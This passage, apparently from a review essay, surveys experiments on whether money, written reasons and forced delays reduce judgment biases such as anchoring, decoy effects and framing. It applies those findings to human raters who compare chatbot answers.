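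The wrong answers offer some support for this explanation. In the working paper that preceded the article, Enke and colleagues (2021) counted how often students gave the detection rate as their answer (80% in the mammogram question). When the question used percentages, 38% did so with the standard bonus and 27% with the very high one. Yet the share of correct answers did not rise, and the average distance from the correct answer hardly changed. Some students apparently replaced the best-known mistake with another. The evidence is modest, because only about 33% of answers were the detection rate when there was no bonus.

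The Cognitive Reflection Test is different because a student who is willing to check her answer can catch the error with arithmetic she already uses. The Nairobi students also got the bat-and-ball puzzle, in which the two items cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. If the ball cost ten shillings, which is the tempting answer, the bat would cost 110 and the total would be 120. With the very high bonus, the share of tempting answers on this test fell by nine percentage points and the share of correct answers rose by ten, so most of the gain probably came from students who would otherwise have given the tempting answer.

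Enke and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, that higher pay helps people overcome a gut response but does little to help them find the right approach to a problem. They present this as an interpretation because they varied the pay and not the students' method. To test it directly, researchers could teach some students to count the positive results and then see whether a bonus helped them more than the others.

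Among students offered the same bonus, an extra minute went with an increase in accuracy of only about one percentage point. This may understate the value of time, because some students are slow because they find a question hard. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, an extra minute went with an increase of 1.8 points, whereas the very high bonus raised accuracy by ten points while adding less than a minute. The bonus seems to have changed how students used their time as well as how much of it they spent.

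Students were also confident in their answers, many of which were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 7, their confidence averaged 6.2 for the Cognitive Reflection Test and the card questions and 5.3 for base rates, and higher pay barely changed these figures. Someone who is sure of a wrong answer has little reason to look for another method. Enke and colleagues also suggest that students may have partly realised that their extra effort was not helping.

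The train pair resembles the bat-and-ball puzzle, so a large enough bonus would probably make a rater do the sum. A bonus could still help with the aspirin pair if it led her to look up the answer, provided the developer allowed this and paid for the time.

### The pull of an irrelevant number

Anchoring is the most similar of the four mistakes to a salience distortion, because in both cases an irrelevant feature affects the judgment. Students whose phone number ended in 0 to 4 entered the first two digits of their year of birth, which gave 19 or 20. The others entered 100 minus those digits, which gave 81 or 80. The number was as uninformative as the brightness of the snacks, and the students could see that it was arbitrary.

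The researchers measured the anchor's effect as a slope, the number of points an estimate rises when the anchor rises by one. The slope would be 0 if students ignored the anchor and 1 if their estimates moved fully in step with it. It was 0.49 both with no bonus and with the standard bonus, and 0.51 with the very high bonus. These figures combine four questions with answers between 0 and 100, including the population of Uzbekistan in millions and the weight of the Eiffel Tower's metal structure in hundreds of tons.

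These results imply that, with the standard bonus, students with an anchor of 19 gave an average estimate of about 22, and those with an anchor of 81 gave about 52. With more than a month's income at stake, the averages were about 25 and 57, although students spent 121 seconds on each question instead of 98. The slope is uncertain and may have fallen to about 0.35, but the two groups would still be more than 20 points apart.

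The slope plays a similar role to g, the weight on salience in the model of ratings, but unlike g, it does not change just because people's answers become less scattered. The Nairobi result is therefore evidence about the distortion itself, regardless of any change in random error.

A common explanation of anchoring is that people start from the number they have seen and move away from it until they reach a plausible value. If so, people who try harder should move further. Enke and colleagues point out that a 2018 model built on this idea predicts less anchoring when accuracy pays more, which is not what they found.

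Earlier experiments disagree about whether pay reduces anchoring. The working paper lists two that found no reduction, including Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's original demonstration in 1974, and three that did. It also describes a 2010 experiment by Joseph Simmons, Robyn LeBoeuf and Leif Nelson that may help reconcile them. Paying for accuracy moved people's estimates further from the anchor when they were sure whether the true value lay above or below it, but not when they were unsure. Few students are likely to know how long light takes to reach Jupiter, so many may have been unsure which way to adjust their estimates.

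If the same holds for ratings, a bonus might work better for raters who know which way they tend to err. A rater who has learned that people overrate bold type could give it less credit, while one who hasn't wouldn't know what to correct. This is a guess, since the evidence comes from estimates of quantities. Rating also differs from the anchoring task in two ways. The researchers made every student compare the true value with the anchor, but nobody makes a rater consider formatting. The students also had to estimate something they mostly didn't know, whereas a rater has both answers in front of her and may be able to find the error by reading.

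### When pay helps, and when it may harm

The Nairobi results fit a pattern described in a 1999 review of financial incentives in experiments. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth concluded that pay helps mainly in tasks where trying harder improves performance. They also found that pay often reduces the spread of people's answers without changing the average. For preference ratings, this would mean less random error but the same shared bias.

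Camerer and Hogarth also wrote that "no replicated study has made rationality violations disappear purely by raising incentives". Most of the research available to them used small payments, so people might still have reasoned correctly for a large enough sum. The Nairobi experiment makes this much less likely for the four mistakes it covers.

Very large payments can make people perform worse. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2009), Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues tested rewards in the United States and India that ranged from small to very large relative to participants' usual pay. The tasks, such as fitting pieces into a frame, memorising sequences and throwing darts, required creativity, memory and motor skill. With some important exceptions, the largest rewards worsened performance. In Nairobi, accuracy on the two hardest question types was three to five points lower with the very high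 bonus than with the standard one, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

A moderate bonus might work better than a month's income if pressure cancelled out some of the benefit of extra thought in Nairobi, but the results for the standard bonus give little support for this. Across the five question types in the table, accuracy was about three points higher with the standard bonus than with none, and the order of the questions could explain that difference.

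### Puzzles and pieces of text

Some differences between rating answers and solving puzzles suggest that bonuses could help raters more than they helped the Nairobi students. The mammogram question is only a few lines long, so a student who gets it wrong has probably read all of it. A rater can go wrong by skipping half of a 300-word answer, and if a bonus led her to read the rest, she might well change her mind. The students were also fairly diligent without a bonus, spending almost a minute and a half even on the quickest type of question, so they are a poor guide to how raters who hurry through pairs for a flat fee would behave. And the students had little chance to learn a better method over two paid questions, while a rater who gets feedback over several weeks might learn one.

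School reading tests are somewhat closer to rating than card puzzles are. The working paper cites a 2012 study by Eric Bettinger in which payments of $20 improved pupils' results in mathematics but not in reading, social science or science. It also cites a 2011 study by Roland Fryer in which payments of $30 and $60 had no effect on mathematics or reading. Other studies of school tests have had mixed results. None of these pupils had to say which of two texts was better.

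Paying for accuracy is harder with preference ratings. Enke and colleagues could pay for correct answers because every question had one. A developer can do this only on questions with known answers. If she instead pays raters for agreeing with one another, she will also reward biases they share, such as a preference for bold type.

Some ratings also require the same reasoning as the puzzles. Suppose a user asks a chatbot the mammogram question. One answer explains under bold headings that a positive result means an 80% chance of cancer, and the other gives 8% in two sentences. A rater who reasons as many of the Nairobi students did will choose the 80% answer, and a bonus may only make her take longer to choose it. Unlike the students, though, she has the right answer on her screen. If that answer includes the count of eight women out of 103, she can follow the method without having to think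 of it, and a bonus might give her a reason to try. If it gives only the figure, she may well think 8% is the mistake.

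## Written reasons: jam tastings and choices people must defend

A bonus gives a rater a motive to think longer but no guidance on how to use the time. Asking her to write down why she prefers an answer is more specific, because she has to find a reason and put it into words. She usually also knows that somebody may read what she writes. Psychologists have mostly studied writing reasons and expecting an audience separately. In some experiments people write reasons that they think nobody will read, and in others they expect to explain their choices but write nothing.

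### Strawberry jam and university courses

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 college students to rate five strawberry jams and compared their ratings with experts' ratings. According to JoVE, which publishes videos about experiments, seven trained panellists had ranked these jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45, so they differed widely in quality. Some students first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others did not.

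The average correlation between a student's ratings and the experts' was 0.55 for students who gave no reasons and 0.11 for those who did, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell exactly in step and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis* repeats the 0.55 figure from a popular book.

In a second study, 243 students considered which courses to take. One group analysed the reasons for their feelings about the courses, another evaluated every attribute of every course, and a third did neither. The first two groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion, which here meant other students' evaluations of the courses. According to Wilson and Schooler, giving reasons drew students' attention to poor criteria, while evaluating every attribute made the courses seem more alike. In the model with two weights, seeing less difference between the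 options means that both b and g are lower, which makes choices more random. A rating form that asks for a separate score on each of ten criteria could have the same effect.

Both studies use other people's opinions as the standard. A student who prefers the jam ranked 32nd has not made a mistake, and if she keeps enjoying it, it's hard to say that writing reasons harmed her.

### Posters that lost their appeal

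Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, dealt with this objection by asking people later how they felt about their own choices. They showed 43 female students five posters. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the students wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. The experimenter threw the written reasons in a bin before the students rated the posters, so they had no audience to please. Each student then chose a poster to take home while nobody was watching.

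Of the 21 students who had not given reasons, 20 took one of the paintings. Of the 22 who had, 14 took a painting and eight took a humorous poster. An average of 25 days later, another experimenter telephoned them to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. On a combined satisfaction score with an average of zero, students who had given reasons scored −0.26 and the others scored 0.26. Just before choosing, though, those who had written reasons gave the poster they went on to pick an average of 8.4 out of 9, compared with 7.9 in the other group.

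In Wilson and colleagues' explanation of the result, someone likes a Monet without knowing exactly why. When she has to give reasons, she mentions what comes to mind easily and sounds plausible, perhaps that a haystack is a dull subject. She then adopts the opinion that her reasons support and chooses accordingly. Over the following weeks she stops thinking about the reasons, her original taste returns, and she likes her choice less.

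The students' notes fit this account. They gave an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, although students who gave no reasons clearly disliked these posters. For the paintings, the numbers were nearly even, at 1.59 and 1.20. The opinion expressed in a student's reasons also had an average correlation of 0.93 with her ratings. That correlation is weak evidence by itself, since people also invent reasons to fit an opinion they already hold. The difference between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence. Average ratings of the humorous posters were 3.9 without reasons and 5.5 with them, while ratings of the paintings were about a point lower with reasons. Random error could make individual choices less predictable, but it would not push ratings of one kind of poster up and the other down in this way.

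If something similar happens in preference ratings, the features most at risk of being underweighted are those a rater senses but can't easily describe, such as a natural tone or well-judged emphasis, rather than those that are easy to mention, such as a list or an extra paragraph.

### Knowledge and can openers

Giving reasons seemed to have less effect on students who had taken more art courses. Among those with fewer courses, it lowered the average rating of the paintings from 7.4 to 5.6 and raised that of the humorous posters from 3.6 to 6.1. Among those with more, the average rose from 6.3 to 6.5 for the paintings and from 4.2 to 5.0 for the humorous posters. Wilson and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people have more consistent beliefs about a subject, so the reasons they think of are likely to support their original opinion. An earlier study of political attitudes had similar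 results. The poster evidence is thin, however, because the researchers had data on art courses for only 35 students and the difference between the more and less experienced ones was not statistically significant.

Writing reasons more often does not seem to solve the problem. Wilson and colleagues mention another of their studies in which people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once. Concentrating on a feeling without trying to explain it did not have this effect.

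They also expect no harm when the real reasons for a preference are easy to state, as with a can opener, which people like or dislike for a few obvious reasons. Checking the train times is more like judging a can opener, because a rater who does the sum can write down the decisive reason in one line. Choosing between two poems or two condolence messages is more like choosing between the posters.

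### Thirty characters before a gamble

People may also write reasons without understanding the problem any better. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Spadoni (2020), in *Motivating Risky Choices Increases Risk Taking*, asked online participants how many boxes to collect from a grid of 100 boxes, one of which hid a bomb. Participants earned a penny for each box, or nothing if they collected the bomb. Half first had to explain their decision in at least 30 characters, which added about a minute.

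The 200 participants who wrote nothing collected an average of 38.6 boxes, and the 189 who gave a reason collected 44.0. Average earnings are highest at 50 boxes, so by that standard the group that gave reasons chose better. But the gain is tiny, since collecting 44 boxes earns 24.6 pence on average and collecting 39 earns 23.8. A cautious person may also reasonably prefer to collect fewer boxes.

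Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how likely they would be to hit the bomb if they collected 35 boxes. Among people who got this wrong, those who had written a reason collected 45.7 boxes and those who had not collected 34.5. Among people who answered correctly, those who had written a reason collected 42.8 and the rest 41.1, a difference that could easily be chance. Writing a reason did not make a correct answer more likely: 59% of those who wrote one answered correctly, compared with 63% of those who did not. The requirement therefore changed the choices of people who misunderstood the gamble, but did not correct their misunderstanding. Bilancini and colleagues suggest that reflecting on the choice made an unclear gamble feel clearer. Similarly, writing a reason could make a rater who doesn't know whether ibuprofen interferes with aspirin more willing to commit to an answer.

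### A worse beer that helps a better one

None of these people expected to defend their reasons in front of others. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, studied people who did, using a known pattern called the attraction effect. Suppose a shopper can buy a six-pack of beer for $1.90 with a quality rating of 65, or one for $2.80 with a rating of 75. Neither is better on both price and quality. Now suppose there is a third beer, which costs $3.10 and is also rated 75. Almost nobody should buy it, because the $2.80 beer is just as good and cheaper. Yet adding this decoy makes people more likely to choose the $2.80 beer. A decoy at $2.20 with a rating of 65 makes them more likely to choose the $1.90 beer instead.

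Simonson offered different sets of products to 372 marketing students. With no decoy, 31% chose the $1.90 beer. Its share rose to 43% when the decoy was a worse version of it and fell to 19% when the decoy was a worse version of its rival. The decoy provides a reason to give for the choice, since anyone can see that one beer is better than the decoy, but it adds no information about how much 90 cents matters compared with ten points of quality.

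He told some students that their choices would stay confidential. The others had to put their names on the questionnaire, and he told them that the class would evaluate their decisions and might ask for their reasons. The table gives the size of the attraction effect for each product, which is its share of choices when it beats the decoy minus its share when its rival beats the decoy.

| Product | Choices confidential | Students expected to justify |
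|---|---|---|
| Beer at $1.90, quality 65 | 16 points | 33 points |
| Beer at $2.80, quality 75 | 10 points | 34 points |
| Car with the smoother ride | 30 points | 48 points |
| Car with the lower fuel consumption | 38 points | 49 points |

Simonson also fitted a logistic formula much like the one with two weights. It had one term for how well each product matched what the student had said was important and another for whether the product beat a decoy. The decoy term had a weight of 1.17 when choices were confidential and 1.61 when students expected to justify them. If two products suited a student equally well, beating the decoy therefore multiplied a product's odds of being chosen over the other by about 3.2 when choices were confidential and 5 when they had to be justified. Students who expected to justify their choices also took longer, 25.7 minutes against 23.0, so the decoy distorted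 choices more in the group that put in more effort.

Participants who weren't promised confidentiality weren't very sure they would have to justify their choices. They put the likelihood at 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 2.2 among those who were promised it. A rater who has to fill in a box after every pair knows that a reason is required.

### Safe choices and defensible ones

People tend to favour a middle option, such as a calculator with more functions than one model and fewer repairs than another. Similarly, Simonson predicted that this tendency would grow when people had to justify their choice. It did in a pilot study with 147 students. In the main experiment, products gained an average of 17.5 points when they became the middle option, but the gain was about the same whether or not students expected to give reasons.

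Another study suggests why the decoy and the middle option might differ. Simonson asked 100 psychology students to predict how a class would react to particular choices. The students thought that choosing a product that beat a decoy would be easier to justify and less likely to attract criticism. They also expected a middle option to attract less criticism, but did not think it would be easier to justify. Similarly, a rater who mainly fears a complaint might call two answers equally good, while one who has to write a reason might look for a visible advantage.

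In the last study, 21 graduate students thought aloud as they chose. One had to pick a supermarket and had rated distance 10 out of 10 for importance and variety only 4. The student first chose A, the closest, but switched to C after noticing that it had more items than B and was half a mile nearer. B was a decoy that mattered only because it made C look good. When students chose a product that beat a decoy without first saying that one attribute mattered more, they tended to talk for longer and mention both advantages and drawbacks. Only 39% of these choices matched the priorities they had stated beforehand, against more than 80% of the other choices. Some of this is selection, because people talk longer about choices they find hard. But it's still a reason not to treat a long, balanced explanation as evidence of a good rating.

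It is less certain how far the beer results extend to other choices. *Fast then Slow* (Gaudeul and Crosetto, 2019) lists several conditions that weaken the attraction effect, such as familiar products, and cites a large experiment with real consumer choices that failed to find it. In most earlier experiments, participants did not receive what they chose. In Gaudeul and Crosetto's experiment, participants bought three litres of petrol from a fixed budget and kept the change. The offers differed in quantity and price, so finding the cheapest took some mental arithmetic. Participants could revise their choice as often as they liked, and were paid according to what they had selected at an unpredictable moment. The decoy influenced them in the first few seconds, and the effect then faded as they worked out the prices. A small effect remained only where the two main offers cost the same per litre.

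The petrol buyers could replace an easy reason with a better one because one offer was cheapest and they knew how to find it. Simonson's students had to decide how much they cared about quality in beer, and more thought would not have given them a fact that settled it. In two older experiments, which Gaudeul and Crosetto also cite, effects of this kind were weaker when people had to hurry. These results suggest that thinking removes a decoy's influence only if it leads people to a better standard for choosing.

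### Two hundred saved, four hundred dead

Asking for written reasons has worked better against framing effects, in which a change in wording alters people's choices. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic example, a disease threatens 600 people. One version offers a choice between a programme that saves 200 people for certain and one that has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The other version describes the same outcomes as deaths, so 400 people die for certain under the first programme. Most people choose the certain programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

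Miller and Fagley (1991), Takemura (1994), and Sieck and Yates (1997) found that wording had less influence on people who had to give reasons. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) found that it had about as much influence on them as on people who didn't.

The results may conflict because people wrote different things. Sieck and Yates asked for a written account of the decision problem before the choice. Someone who sets out the whole problem has a fair chance of noticing that if 200 of 600 people live, 400 die. LeBoeuf and Shafir asked people to justify their choices, which a person can do using only the wording she was given, for example by writing that "saving 200 people is better than risking everyone". They also found that people who enjoy thinking were just as susceptible to framing as others when they saw only one version of the problem, but more consistent when they saw both. The experiments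 involved different participants, so the kind of writing may explain only part of the conflict.

The framing problem includes the information people need to avoid being swayed by its wording, and describing the problem fully brings that information out. In the beer problem, a full description only makes it clearer that one of the three beers is better than another.

### When an audience improves judgment

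In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on how people make judgments when they expect to explain them to someone else. This accountability reduced bias when people had made mistakes through inattention and could correct them by looking more carefully at the information they had. It did little when they needed a method they had never learned, much as money did little for answers to the mammogram question in Nairobi. It increased bias when the biased choice was the easiest to justify, or when people used information that looked relevant but wasn't.

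Tetlock and Boettger found in 1989 that accountability worsened the dilution effect, in which useless facts weaken people's use of useful ones. For example, someone predicting a student's grades from her hours of study may make a less confident prediction after also learning how often she plays tennis. People who expect to explain themselves try to take everything into account, including irrelevant facts. This is a particular concern for ratings because padding in a response is irrelevant information.

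The kind of audience matters too. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) tested a model of how people respond to being accountable. People who know what the audience thinks and have not yet taken a position can move towards the audience's view. Those who don't know the audience's view have to anticipate objections from several sides, which makes them examine their own reasoning. Those who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending what they said. *Do the Right Thing* found that accountability could lead advertising agency staff to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

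The timing of the requirement matters for a related reason. Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarises an experiment by Tetlock in which people judged the evidence from a murder trial. Telling them they would have to justify their verdict improved their judgment only if they learned this before seeing the evidence. People told afterwards had already interpreted the evidence and could only look back for support.

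Lerner and Tetlock add that the audience should care more about how people reach a judgment than about which one they reach. An audience that wants a particular answer gives people a reason to give it. An audience interested in the process encourages people to check their work, though they can also learn to perform the process for show. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that people also have to respect whoever will question them.

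Simonson's students met two of these conditions, since they knew before choosing that they would be evaluated, and most could only guess how their classmates ranked price and quality. The attraction effect still grew, because a reason that anyone would accept is more useful when the audience's tastes are unknown. Not knowing the audience's views seems to help only when anticipating its objections would lead a person towards the better choice.

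### Defending "more detailed"

A rater who has to justify choosing the long answer about ibuprofen can write that it is more detailed, which anyone can confirm without knowing pharmacology. The claim also sounds like a reason, since "argument length equals argument strength" is among the common rules of thumb people use to judge a message quickly (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015). If she prefers the short answer because she half remembers a warning on a packet, she has much less to write. "More accurate" would be the right reason, but she can't support that medical claim, and a reviewer might challenge it. Requiring a reason could therefore lead her to choose the long answer, which is easier to justify, even when her hunch is correct.

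The size of this effect is unknown, because the experiments with jam, posters and beer didn't involve chatbot answers. For illustration, if justification raised g by 38%, as it did the weight on Simonson's decoys, a rater who can't perceive quality would go from picking the showier answer 62% of the time, at a g of 0.5, to picking it 67% of the time.

An easy reason can also count against a noticeable feature, such as length. "This is just padding" is as simple to write as "this is more detailed". Raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment had to justify their choices, and they mostly rejected the padded versions. When the extra length adds some content, though, a rater has to know the subject to tell which description fits.

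Instructions can affect whether written reasons help, because they can reveal what the audience wants. If a developer's guidelines praise thorough answers, a rater can choose first and cite thoroughness afterwards, knowing that reason will be acceptable. Rejecting explanations that look careless may have a similar effect if reviewers assume longer explanations are more careful. Guidelines that describe how to check an answer, without hinting at what good answers look like, would come closer to the conditions in Lerner and Tetlock's review.

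### Before or after the choice

A form can ask raters for their reasons before or after they choose. Writing the reason first can change the choice, which helped in the framing experiments and hurt with the posters. If raters learn only after choosing that they must explain themselves, the requirement can't have influenced their choice. The developer may still get an explanation to inspect, but by then the rater is defending a position.

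This separation lasts only for the first pair. By the second, the rater knows she will be asked for a reason after each choice, and she can look for one while she reads. She is then in much the same position as Simonson's students, even though the form asks for the reason last. To study reasons given purely afterwards, an experimenter would have to request them on a few pairs without warning, and raters would soon come to expect those requests too.

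A researcher could test which part of a justification matters by randomly assigning raters to write no reason, a private reason, or a reason that a reviewer will read, and by varying whether they write it before or after choosing. Each group would need some pairs that differ only in formatting and some with a known error. If private reasons were enough to make raters favour lists, the cause would be the one Wilson and colleagues propose, and removing the reviewer would not help. If only reviewed reasons had this effect, the developer could still ask for reasons but change who reads them.

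The wording of the request is easier to change. A rater can answer "Why is this answer better?" with any advantage she can name. A developer could instead ask her to copy out the claim most likely to be wrong in each answer and say how she checked it. Some researchers similarly ask people who judge web pages to quote the text that supports their rating. In the train pair, the claim to check is the arrival time. In the aspirin pair, it is the sentence about the two drugs, and the rater may have to write that she couldn't check it. The developer can then send the pair to a pharmacist, provided that the form accepts this answer and the rater is paid for giving it.

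## Delay, pay and justification compared in one online experiment

The experiments with flour coupons, card puzzles and beer each tested one aid on its own task, so they can't show whether a rater would gain more from a delay, a bonus or a request for reasons. Comparing the aids requires similar people to answer the same questions with different aids. *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* (Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol, 2020) compared a delay with a written justification in this way. Members of the same group then ran a larger experiment, published online in 2022, which added a bonus. They recruited 3,667 adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly assigned them to 18 conditions of about 200 people each.

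### Five questions with a tempting answer

Everyone in the larger experiment answered five multiple-choice questions, each with a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. Three came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, including the bat-and-ball puzzle. Another asked whether the statements "all living things need water" and "roses need water" prove that roses are living things. They don't prove it, even though roses are living things. The last described Claire, a former student activist, and asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. "Bank teller" is more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

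Two comparison groups had no aid. One went straight to the questions and the other first wrote four sentences about an object. Their scores were similar, so the researchers combined them. The main aids worked like this:

- **Forced delay.** People could not submit an answer for 10 seconds, or for 20 seconds in a separate condition. The screen told them to consider their answer carefully.
- **Justification.** People explained each answer in at least one sentence.
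- **Bonus.** People earned £0.20 for each correct answer, up to £1, on top of a fee of £0.42. People in the other conditions earned £0.20 for following the instructions.
- **Debiasing training.** Before the test, people tried three other questions with tempting answers, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark (none, because it was Noah). The short version told them the right answers. The long version also explained the biases and had people write four sentences about what they had learned. In both versions, a prompt during the test told them to pause and reconsider their first answer.

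The average scores and intervals below follow from the distributions of scores that the researchers published.

| Condition | Median time on the five questions | Average score out of 5 | Gain over no aid (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | about 90 seconds | 2.24 | |
| 10-second delay | 100 seconds | 2.22 | −0.02 (−0.30 to 0.25) |
| 20-second delay | 139 seconds | 2.28 | 0.04 (−0.24 to 0.32) |
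| Bonus | 105 seconds | 2.53 | 0.29 (0.02 to 0.57) |
| Justification | 389 seconds | 2.55 | 0.30 (0.03 to 0.58) |
| Short training | 113 seconds | 2.75 | 0.51 (0.23 to 0.78) |
| Long training | 127 seconds | 3.17 | 0.93 (0.66 to 1.19) |

The researchers conclude that training, justification and bonuses improve reasoning and that brief delays do not. The gains, in standard deviations, were 0.58 for the long training, 0.31 for the short training, 0.19 for justification, 0.18 for the bonus and 0.02 for the 20-second delay.

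The 10-second delay had little chance to work because people without an aid already took about 18 seconds per question, so it held up only the fastest. The 20-second delay did slow people down, to a median of 28 seconds per question, but their scores were no better. The interval rules out a gain of more than about a third of a question. The researchers note that a much longer delay might help where people react emotionally. They cite an experiment in which a 15-minute delay made people less likely to reject offers in a bargaining game, possibly because their anger had faded. If so, a long delay may do little for preference ratings, because raters probably aren't angry at many answers.

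The evidence for the bonus and the justification is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Each beat the two comparison groups combined, but clearly beat only one of them when the researchers checked the groups separately. Neither result would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of conditions the researchers tested. The gap between the bonus and the 20-second delay is also small enough to be due to chance, and only the training differs clearly from the rest.

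The bonus was much smaller than the month's income offered in Nairobi, yet accuracy was about six percentage points higher with it. Small sums may be enough to make online workers check a puzzle they would otherwise rush, but the interval is wide and the true gain could be close to zero.

### Tempting mistakes and slips

A higher score can come from fewer shared mistakes or fewer random ones. The three Cognitive Reflection Test questions partly separate the two, because they also offered wrong answers that few people find tempting. Choosing one of these, such as a price of nine pence for the ball, is more like a random slip than a shared mistake.

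Without an aid, people chose an average of 2.53 tempting answers and made 0.23 slips. With the bonus, they chose 2.21 tempting answers and made about as many slips. With justification, they chose 2.30 tempting answers and made 0.15 slips. The drop in tempting answers with justification could be due to chance, but the drop in slips probably isn't. If these results carried over to ratings, a bonus would be more useful for reducing shared bias, and written reasons for reducing random error. However, the differences are small and these comparisons were not planned as the main test, so the results are little more than a reason to run another experiment.

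People were poor judges of how much an aid had helped them. In another condition, participants told to rely on reason instead of emotion reported doing so 0.93 standard deviations more than the comparison group, but their average score was 2.25. The bonus raised scores without changing how people said they had thought. A developer who judged the instruction and the bonus by asking raters how carefully they had worked would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both.

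Asking people to answer within ten seconds, however, lowered the average score to 1.64, and a five-second limit lowered it to 1.53, although many people overran. Both limits increased tempting answers and slips. Removing a deadline that raters struggle to meet therefore looks more useful than adding a delay for raters who already have enough time.

### When the trick is in the wording

In the 2020 experiment, 1,748 people answered four questions that depend more on careful reading than on arithmetic. One asked what place you are in after you pass the runner in second place. The answer is second, but many people say first.

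Isler and colleagues asked one group to think for at least 20 seconds before each answer but did not lock the button to enforce this. About 45% answered too early at least once, and the group scored no better than people without an aid. The researchers thought the early answers might explain why the delay did not help. The later experiment made early answers impossible, and the delay again did not improve scores.

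People who waited the full 20 seconds every time averaged 2.70 correct answers out of four, compared with 2.02 for those who didn't. But careful people are also more likely to follow instructions, so the waiting may not have caused the difference. The same problem arises when a developer finds from timing records that slow raters are more accurate. Forcing fast raters to wait may not change their ratings.

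Requiring a justification helped much more here than in the later experiment. It raised scores by 0.40 to 0.47 standard deviations, depending on the comparison group, and debiasing training raised them by 0.45 to 0.52. Combining the two was not clearly better than using either alone. Perhaps writing an explanation helps on these questions because people have to reread the wording to explain their answers. If so, it should help most with raters who skim, such as those who miss a sentence in the middle of a long response.

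People who received training scored about as well as people who had to justify their answers, but justifying took much longer. The justification group spent an average of 250 seconds on the four questions, compared with 82 seconds for the trained group and 77 seconds for people who had only done a neutral writing task beforehand. The trained group got more answers right than the neutral-task group in almost the same time, which suggests that how people used their time mattered more than how much they had. The training itself took several minutes, but a rater would need it only once if its effect lasted, which neither experiment tested.

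### A quick answer, then a second thought

In the two-response technique, people answer quickly and can then revise their answer. Psychologists use it to separate a first impression from a considered judgment, because both come from the same person on the same question. In the larger experiment, people had to give a first answer within five seconds. They then saw that answer again and had to wait at least ten seconds before confirming or changing it.

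Average scores rose from about 1.6 on the rushed first answer to 2.1 on the second. People who answered only once, at their own pace, scored 2.24, so the rise only offset the loss from rushing and isn't evidence that reflection helped.

A second version also asked for a written reason with the revised answer. Scores rose from about 1.7 to 2.2, again no higher than without any aid. People who wrote reasons without a rushed first answer scored 2.55, but the gap between 2.2 and 2.55 is barely larger than chance would explain. If the gap is real, people who answered in a rush first may have used their reasons to defend that answer, as research on accountability would predict for people who have committed to a position.

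A developer could use the technique to find out how formatting affects raters. If many of them choose the answer with bold type in five seconds and switch after reading, the bold type influences their first choices but not their considered ones. These results give no reason to use the technique to get better final ratings. An experimenter who leaves out a group that answers once at its own speed could easily believe that the technique improves them.

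### Survey text that appears slowly

*Forcing respondents of online surveys to slow down* (Revilla, Ochoa and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2010 experiment in which Kapelner and Chandler tested two ways to slow down survey takers on Mechanical Turk. One version of the survey disabled the continue button for a set time. A stricter version, called Kapcha, also faded in the words of each question and its answer options at 250 words a minute, so nobody could skip straight to the options. Both versions improved the quality of the answers, and Kapcha improved it more. But more people gave up on the survey, especially with Kapcha, so some of the improvement may have come from impatient people leaving.

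Revilla and colleagues repeated the comparison with members of a survey panel in Mexico. They added a version in which each page showed the question first, then the answer options, then the button. Each group had between 200 and 250 people. At the fixed speed of 250 words a minute, each of the three methods lengthened the median survey time from 23 minutes to 33 or 34.

The survey included 16 questions about drinks, each asked twice with the scale reversed the second time, and pairs of opposite statements about cars, which made it possible to measure how often people contradicted themselves. Inconsistency fell by 19% with the locked button and by 23% when the parts of the question appeared in order. With the fading text it fell by 11%, which could be chance. The median person was about as consistent as before, so the improvement came mostly from people with the most erratic answers. In a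 rating task, that would mean less random error from careless raters. None of the survey questions had a correct answer, so the experiment provides no evidence about biases that people share.

People disliked being slowed down. Complaints about speed rose from 8% to between 29% and 41%, although the share who abandoned the survey did not clearly change at the fixed speed. Other groups first took a reading test that set a pace for them, usually a slower one. Of those who had the locked button at that pace, 47% abandoned the survey, compared with 30% of those who could go at their own pace.

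The design of the page can also undo the benefit of a delay. One long grid contained an instruction that only an attentive reader would notice. Without a delay, 24% of people followed it, and with the locked button 34% did. In the two versions that revealed the text gradually, only 3% and 8% did. As soon as people ticked one option in the first column of the grid, the next column appeared, and they moved on without reading the rest. A rating page that revealed one answer and then the other could push people to decide before they had finished reading, unless the developer designed it carefully.

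### Waiting for advice

The most encouraging result for a forced wait comes from a task in which people waited before seeing advice that might mislead them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with explanations, but it overlooked the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

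Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. Some waited 30 seconds while a message said that the system was processing the image, some had to click a button to see the suggestion, and some made their own choice and could then revise it. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom used two of the nine designs in the experiment.

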